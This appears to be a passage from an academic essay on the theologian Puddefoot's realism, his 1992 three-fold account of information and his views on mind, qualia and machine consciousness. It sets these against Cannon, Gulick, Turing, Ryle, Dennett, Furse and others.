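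The American philosopher of religion Dale Cannon drew the opposite lesson about tyranny in *Some Aspects of Polanyi's Version of Realism*. He wrote that truth and reality were "sacred, impassioning ideals" for Polanyi, and that fanatics go wrong by confusing their descriptions of reality with reality itself. They give their own account of justice the devotion that belongs to justice. People who keep the two apart expect reality to go beyond anything they have said about it, so they stay open to correction. Cannon also thought that people have a direct, tacit acquaintance with things before they describe them, and can check their descriptions against it. If so, Puddefoot's second step is false, because people can test a description without getting outside every human way of knowing.

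Puddefoot answered that everyone, including the followers of tyrants, is inspired by what they hold to be true, and that when people say reality compels their assent, they hide the choice they have made. As Gulick pointed out in *Beyond Epistemology to Realms of Meaning*, Cannon already addresses part of this objection in the paper by saying that people should keep every version of an ideal open to question. Puddefoot's objection still counts against using acquaintance as a test, since a fanatic may feel closely acquainted with the truth. But Cannon can explain what the fanatic has got wrong more easily than Puddefoot can.

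For Gulick, something is real if it exists independently of our knowing it, and he relied on the senses to keep people in touch with such things. He had once counted the plastic of a hairbrush as real but not its function, and his critics persuaded him that this was too narrow. He still kept the test, arguing that without it people will settle questions of truth by politics and the strong will win, which was what Polanyi had opposed when the Soviet state directed scientific research. He also thought that a plausible account of what exists protects people from extremism better than a "nihilistic stance" does. That phrase is unfair to Puddefoot, who set out standards for deciding whom to trust.

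Other contributors gave Puddefoot some support. Mullins objected that sensation reaches us through the body and what we have learned, so it cannot be a neutral test of what is real. Sanders argued that a feeling of contact with reality is only where inquiry begins, and that a new idea must still be accepted by the standards of a tradition. He concluded that what counts as real is relative to that tradition. Gulick replied that in that case "Anything is real if a person or community believes it so", and the powers of the Azande oracle would be real too.

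Puddefoot's reply works as practical advice, because it gives people a reason to trust particle physicists over tobacco companies and to be wary of any church or party that punishes dissent. But it does not explain what makes a creed false. A community that deceives itself believes something untrue, and Puddefoot cannot explain "untrue" as "not what we trust" without circular reasoning. The dissenters he admired raise the same problem for him. Someone who says that the official harvest figures are wrong is talking about the harvest, and needs the statement to be true before anyone else accepts it. When chemists rejected Polanyi's theory of how gases cling to surfaces, they were a trustworthy community by Puddefoot's standards, but they were mistaken at the time, not just in the view of later chemists.

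*Resonance Realism* contains a better answer than the one he gave in 2000. In it, the echo comes partly from a world that no community controls, so a theory can win everyone's trust and still get no response when somebody tests it. That is enough for chemistry but less help with religion, because Puddefoot offered no way to tell whether a congregation that feels its creed resonate is hearing God or mainly its own members.

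## Computers, the mind and the soul: the way to the 1996 book

Resonance, as Puddefoot described it, needs somebody to feel it. A computer can store a theory and compare its predictions with the results, but whether it feels anything when they agree is a separate question. Puddefoot approached that question in essays on what information is (1992) and on the difference between a life as an observer describes it and as the person living it experiences it (2007–08). His book on computers and the soul came out between them, in 1996.

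### Three kinds of information

"Information and Creation" appeared in 1992 in the proceedings of the Third European Conference on Science and Theology. In it Puddefoot separated three things that people call information. Peacocke summarises them in a 1994 article for the journal *Zygon*. *Counting-information* is the quantity that communications engineers measure. *Shaping-information* is giving form to something, the meaning of the Latin verb *informare*. *Meaning-information* is knowledge in the everyday sense.

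The American mathematician Claude Shannon published an exact definition of the engineers' quantity in the 1940s. A message whose probability is *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, whatever it means. If a sender picks one word from a list of eight, all equally likely, *p* is 1/8 and the message carries three bits. Marais (2001), in *The Use of Information Concepts in the Dialogue Between Science and Theology*, points out that on this measure a string of random letters contains a lot of information and a single letter repeated many times contains very little.

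Puddefoot also explained how the three connect. Counting-information has to shape a person's brain before the person can learn anything from it. Suppose a school texts its pupils to say that an exam is off. A pupil's phone receives a certain number of bits, the words on the screen change the state of the pupil's brain, and the pupil now knows that the exam is off. A pupil who can't read English receives the same number of bits but doesn't learn about the exam from them.

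A computer plainly receives counting-information, and its input reshapes its memory, but neither fact shows that the input means anything to the computer. The distinction does not show that the input means nothing to it either, because someone who thinks that minds are computers can reply that sufficiently elaborate shaping is meaning.

Puddefoot drew on the same essay when he replied to Rorty that a closed conversation runs down. The idea comes from the second law of thermodynamics, by which the entropy, or disorder, of a closed system never decreases. A hot cup of tea in a perfectly insulated box cools until it is as warm as the air around it, and then little changes. A closed conversation is similar in one way. Once everyone can predict the next remark, its probability is close to one, so it carries almost no information, because −log₂ 1 is zero.

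But the comparison is loose. The molecules in the box become more disordered, so an exact description of them would need more bits. A plant or a refrigerator avoids running down because it takes in usable energy. Peacocke notes that counting-information and energy are different concepts, even though they always go together in the world we observe. Puddefoot's point about conversation is plausible without the physics, since people who hear only one another have nobody else to correct them.

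Peacocke found a theological use for the 1992 essay, although he was one of the critical realists whom Puddefoot attacked. He suggested that God acts by putting information into the world as a whole, much as a person's whole state of mind affects which brain cells fire. God could then bring about particular events without breaking any law of nature. Peacocke admitted that nobody could explain how God puts in information without also putting in energy.

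### The 1996 book

The library catalogue lists *God and the mind machine* (1996) under computers, artificial intelligence, religion and eschatology (the study of death, judgement and the life to come). In 1993–94 Puddefoot had been writing a book that drew on *Resonance Realism*. None of the headings refers to realism or the theory of knowledge, so they don't suggest that this was the same book, but they are too broad to rule it out.

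The book's eschatology heading may reflect proposals like that of the American physicist Frank Tipler, who had recently connected eschatology with computers in *The Physics of Immortality*, but only the book itself could confirm this. *The Fathers, Computers and Us* (Edwards, 2025) explains that Tipler defined a living being as something that codes information, and argued that everyone who has ever lived will live again in digital form at the end of the universe.

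The Polanyi Society's *Books Reviewed*, an index of most of the reviews in its periodical from 1984–85 to July 2017, lists Kennedy's review of *Logic and Affirmation* but no review of the later book. This is surprising, because Puddefoot was then the Society's British coordinator and wrote for the periodical himself. He reviewed Joan Crewdson's book on Polanyi and Christian doctrine in 1995–96, and in 2000–01 he reviewed two books by William Dembski, an American who argues that science can detect design in nature.

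No review elsewhere or description from SPCK has been found, and the title and a few subject headings are not enough to reconstruct the book's argument. The best guide to Puddefoot's view of the mind is an essay he wrote more than ten years later, which refers readers to "Information and Creation" for an earlier statement of the same view. He therefore seems to have held this view both before and after 1996, and the book is unlikely to contradict it.

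### Outside-in and inside-out

Puddefoot wrote the essay "What Is a Biography?" for the discussion in Wetherick and colleagues, explaining why the new biography of Polanyi had disappointed him. He complained that most biographies report that something happened to a person and that the person then did something, as though the one led straight to the other. But the same misfortune can ruin one person and spur another on, depending on how each of them takes it. How they take it belongs to what Puddefoot called the *inside-out*, a person's life as that person experiences it, as distinct from the *outside-in*, the life as an observer describes it.

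Puddefoot thought a biographer should look for the books, places and people to which the subject kept returning, because those had resonated most, and then try to see the world as the subject saw it. He took part of this from *Meaning*, in which Polanyi and Prosch compare knowing another mind with studying a chess master. The student relies on the master's moves to grasp the strategy behind them, rather than reducing the master's mind to the moves. Puddefoot thought this was still not enough, because the student has found a pattern in what someone does but has yet to learn what it is like to be that person.

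He did not find this easy himself. He lists nine things a biographer of Polanyi must take into account, including a belief in free speech and a fear that the forces of darkness usually win. Most are convictions a reader could gather from Polanyi's books.

The essay then turns to the philosophy of mind. Puddefoot used the philosophers' term *qualia* for the felt qualities of experience, such as how pain feels, and called them "completely invisible to science", since a dentist can see a patient's tooth decay but not the ache. He thought that a being needs only to be "a particular kind of body-with-a-brain" to have such experiences, and does not need a soul in the sense of some extra kind of stuff. He summed up this view as "mind is the world-orientation of body". He welcomed philosophers' attacks on the idea of soul-stuff, but thought they went too far when they also discarded the "I" who looks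 out from inside.

Christians can give up soul-stuff and still believe in the resurrection of the dead, which they profess in the creeds. If a person is a body of a certain kind, that person could live again if God remade the body. Puddefoot does not discuss this in the essay. He writes that several people who knew Polanyi have "joined him on a distant shore", which could be a statement of faith or just a kind way to speak of the dead.

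### Turing, Ryle and Dennett

Puddefoot names three writers who might doubt that the inside-out needs any attention, but he does not examine their arguments. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), the English mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected critics to object that a machine might do well in the game without feeling anything. He replied that, by that standard, the only way to be sure a man thinks is to be that man, and that people usually avoid the problem by politely assuming everyone thinks.

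Turing did not deny that consciousness is mysterious, so he and Puddefoot could agree that people have experiences, but they differ over evidence. If experience is invisible from outside, Puddefoot cannot observe his neighbour's any more than a machine's. Turing also answered the objection that machines cannot think because God gives souls only to human beings, saying that an all-powerful God could give a soul to an elephant. Puddefoot could not have used that objection, since he did not think minds need soul-stuff.

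In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle mocked the idea of a separate mind as "the ghost in the machine". He compared people who believe in it with a visitor who has seen all the colleges and libraries in Oxford and then asks where the university is. For Ryle, playing chess intelligently means playing in a certain way, for example by learning from mistakes, and requires no second, hidden performance behind the moves. Ryle's account supports Puddefoot's rejection of soul-stuff, but it explains intelligence better than it explains pain. Two patients may sit equally still in a waiting room although only one has toothache. Ryle can say that the one with toothache is more disposed to groan, but the ache seems to be the reason for that disposition.

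Dennett, an American philosopher, is harder to answer. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991) he attacked what he called the Cartesian Theatre, a supposed place in the brain where everything comes together for an inner spectator. Puddefoot's "I" that looks out from inside may sound like that spectator, but he could reply that the whole living body has the experience, without a separate observer inside it.

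Dennett's earlier paper "Quining Qualia" (1988) is a bigger problem for Puddefoot. It describes two coffee tasters who have stopped enjoying a coffee they used to like. One believes that it tastes the same to him but his standards have changed, while the other believes that the taste has changed and his standards haven't. Neither can be sure just by attending to the taste, because his memory of the old taste may have altered. Tests on their tongues and brains might help to show whether each man is right. If so, people can be wrong about their own qualia, and scientists can find out more about qualia than Puddefoot allowed.

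Puddefoot needed only the weaker claim that science can learn a good deal about experience from what people say and do without sharing that experience. An optician can discover that a child does not see red and green as other children do, but still does not see as the child sees. Dennett would deny that the optician is missing any further fact, and neither he nor Puddefoot has an argument that the other would have to accept.

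Puddefoot's view also has a gap. If being the right kind of body is enough for having experiences, something about those bodies must make the difference. He does not say what that is, though bodies are what scientists study.

### Why a death matters

Puddefoot's strongest reason for caring about the inside-out was moral. He argued that when a tyrant kills millions, the tragedy is that so many "centres of experience" come to an end. He thought John Donne's remark that "any man's death diminishes me" was not enough, because other people must matter in themselves. If people were only functional machines, he saw no reason why a death should matter more than switching off a computer that had done its job, or why anyone should keep alive a person who was no longer useful.

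This argument relies on two meanings of "function". Philosophers who call the mind functional mean that mental states are defined by their causes and effects. Pain, for example, is the state that injury causes and that makes the sufferer cry out and pull away. They do not mean that people exist to be useful to others. Someone can accept this account of pain and still think that a woman's hopes and attachments make her life valuable in itself. And even if it would be terrible for people to have no inner life, that does not show that they have one.

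Puddefoot's reasoning is more convincing as an account of what death takes away, but it needs two additions. Cows presumably have experiences too, so something else must explain why most people think a human death is worse than a cow's. And killing a patient under anaesthetic is as wrong as killing one who is awake, so the experiences the patient would have had later must also count. This second point also affects the comparison with a computer, because someone can switch a computer back on. If a computer did have experiences, switching it off for the night would be like anaesthesia, and erasing it would be more like death.

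### Furse's robots

A Christian could also begin with behaviour, as Furse (1986) did in *The Theology of Robots*, writing as both a believer and a researcher in artificial intelligence. He argued that we call people intelligent because of how they behave, not because we have looked inside their heads, and that anyone who wanted more than this from a machine would have to dissect a Martian before deciding whether it was intelligent. He argued similarly that, since we assume other people are conscious, it is natural to assume the same of a machine that tells us about its thoughts and intentions.

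Furse thought that feelings were no obstacle. He divided emotion into two processes, one that determines which emotion to have and how strongly, and another that expresses it. He saw no reason why a computer could not run both, and gave the example of PARRY, a program that simulated a paranoid person. He extended the argument to theology, suggesting that a robot that read the Bible might want to become a Christian, and that God might want to save it. He wrote that switching off a robot could be compared with murder, though not straightforwardly, because robots might otherwise live for ever and it might be better for them to die.

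Furse also mentions the philosopher Aaron Sloman's distinction between simulating and replicating, which helps Puddefoot. Sloman had pointed out that a computer can simulate a hurricane without making anything wet, but a replicated hurricane would make things wet. We cannot tell from PARRY's suspicious replies whether it felt suspicious, and Puddefoot would ask whether Furse's two processes replicate an emotion or only simulate one.

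Barker (1987), in *Edmund Furse's 'The Theology of Robots'*, made a similar objection. He argued that if a simulation and a replica behave alike, we cannot tell from their behaviour which is which. The robots in *Star Wars* behave intelligently, but only because there are actors inside them. Barker saw no reason to suppose that switching off a computer would have moral implications. His reasoning differed from Puddefoot's. He thought that free will separated people from computers, because anyone can predict what a computer will do by running the same program on a second machine. But predictability does not answer Puddefoot's question, because an animal could be in pain even if we could predict its every move.

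Furse's comparison with other people is weaker than he thought, but it has some force. Other people share our kind of body and childhood as well as our behaviour, so we have more reason to believe that they feel as we do. Puddefoot cannot complete his case by appealing to empathy. He praised George Eliot because readers of *Middlemarch* come to know what it is like to be Dorothea Brooke, but Dorothea is fictional. If readers can empathise so fully with a character who never existed, their empathy with a machine's words would not show that the machine has a mind.

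### Could a machine have an inside-out?

Nothing in Puddefoot's essay rules out a conscious machine. He wrote that being the right kind of body-with-a-brain is enough for having experiences, but he didn't say it was necessary. Earlier he had warned biographers against confusing what is sufficient for a result with what is necessary. He did define being a mind as being a body that has experiences, which seems to exclude a program without a body. A robot might qualify if its circuits counted as a brain. In his remark about switching off a computer, he assumes without argument that the computers of his day had no inside-out. By his own reasoning, destroying a machine that did have one would matter.

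Other Christians have gone further, including Bjork (2008), who argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Soul* that a machine with a real mind would not conflict with biblical teaching about the soul, human worth or the image of God, so Christian theology does not depend on such a machine being impossible.

In 1986 Furse expected robots to perform most of the intelligent tasks that people do within a hundred years, and possibly within fifty. Today's AI systems already perform many of them, but by Puddefoot's criterion each improvement is another fact about the outside-in. Edwards writes that if computers show every outward sign of thinking, we may infer either that they have subjectivity, an inner life of their own, or that thinking does not require it. Puddefoot's criterion requires an inner life, and a better test score is compatible with either conclusion. Edwards is more favourable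 to AI than this may suggest, and doubts that Christians should value feeling so highly, since the fourth-century monk Evagrius taught novices to free themselves from passion. But Evagrius was teaching people who already had feelings, so his advice gives no reason to think that a machine has any.
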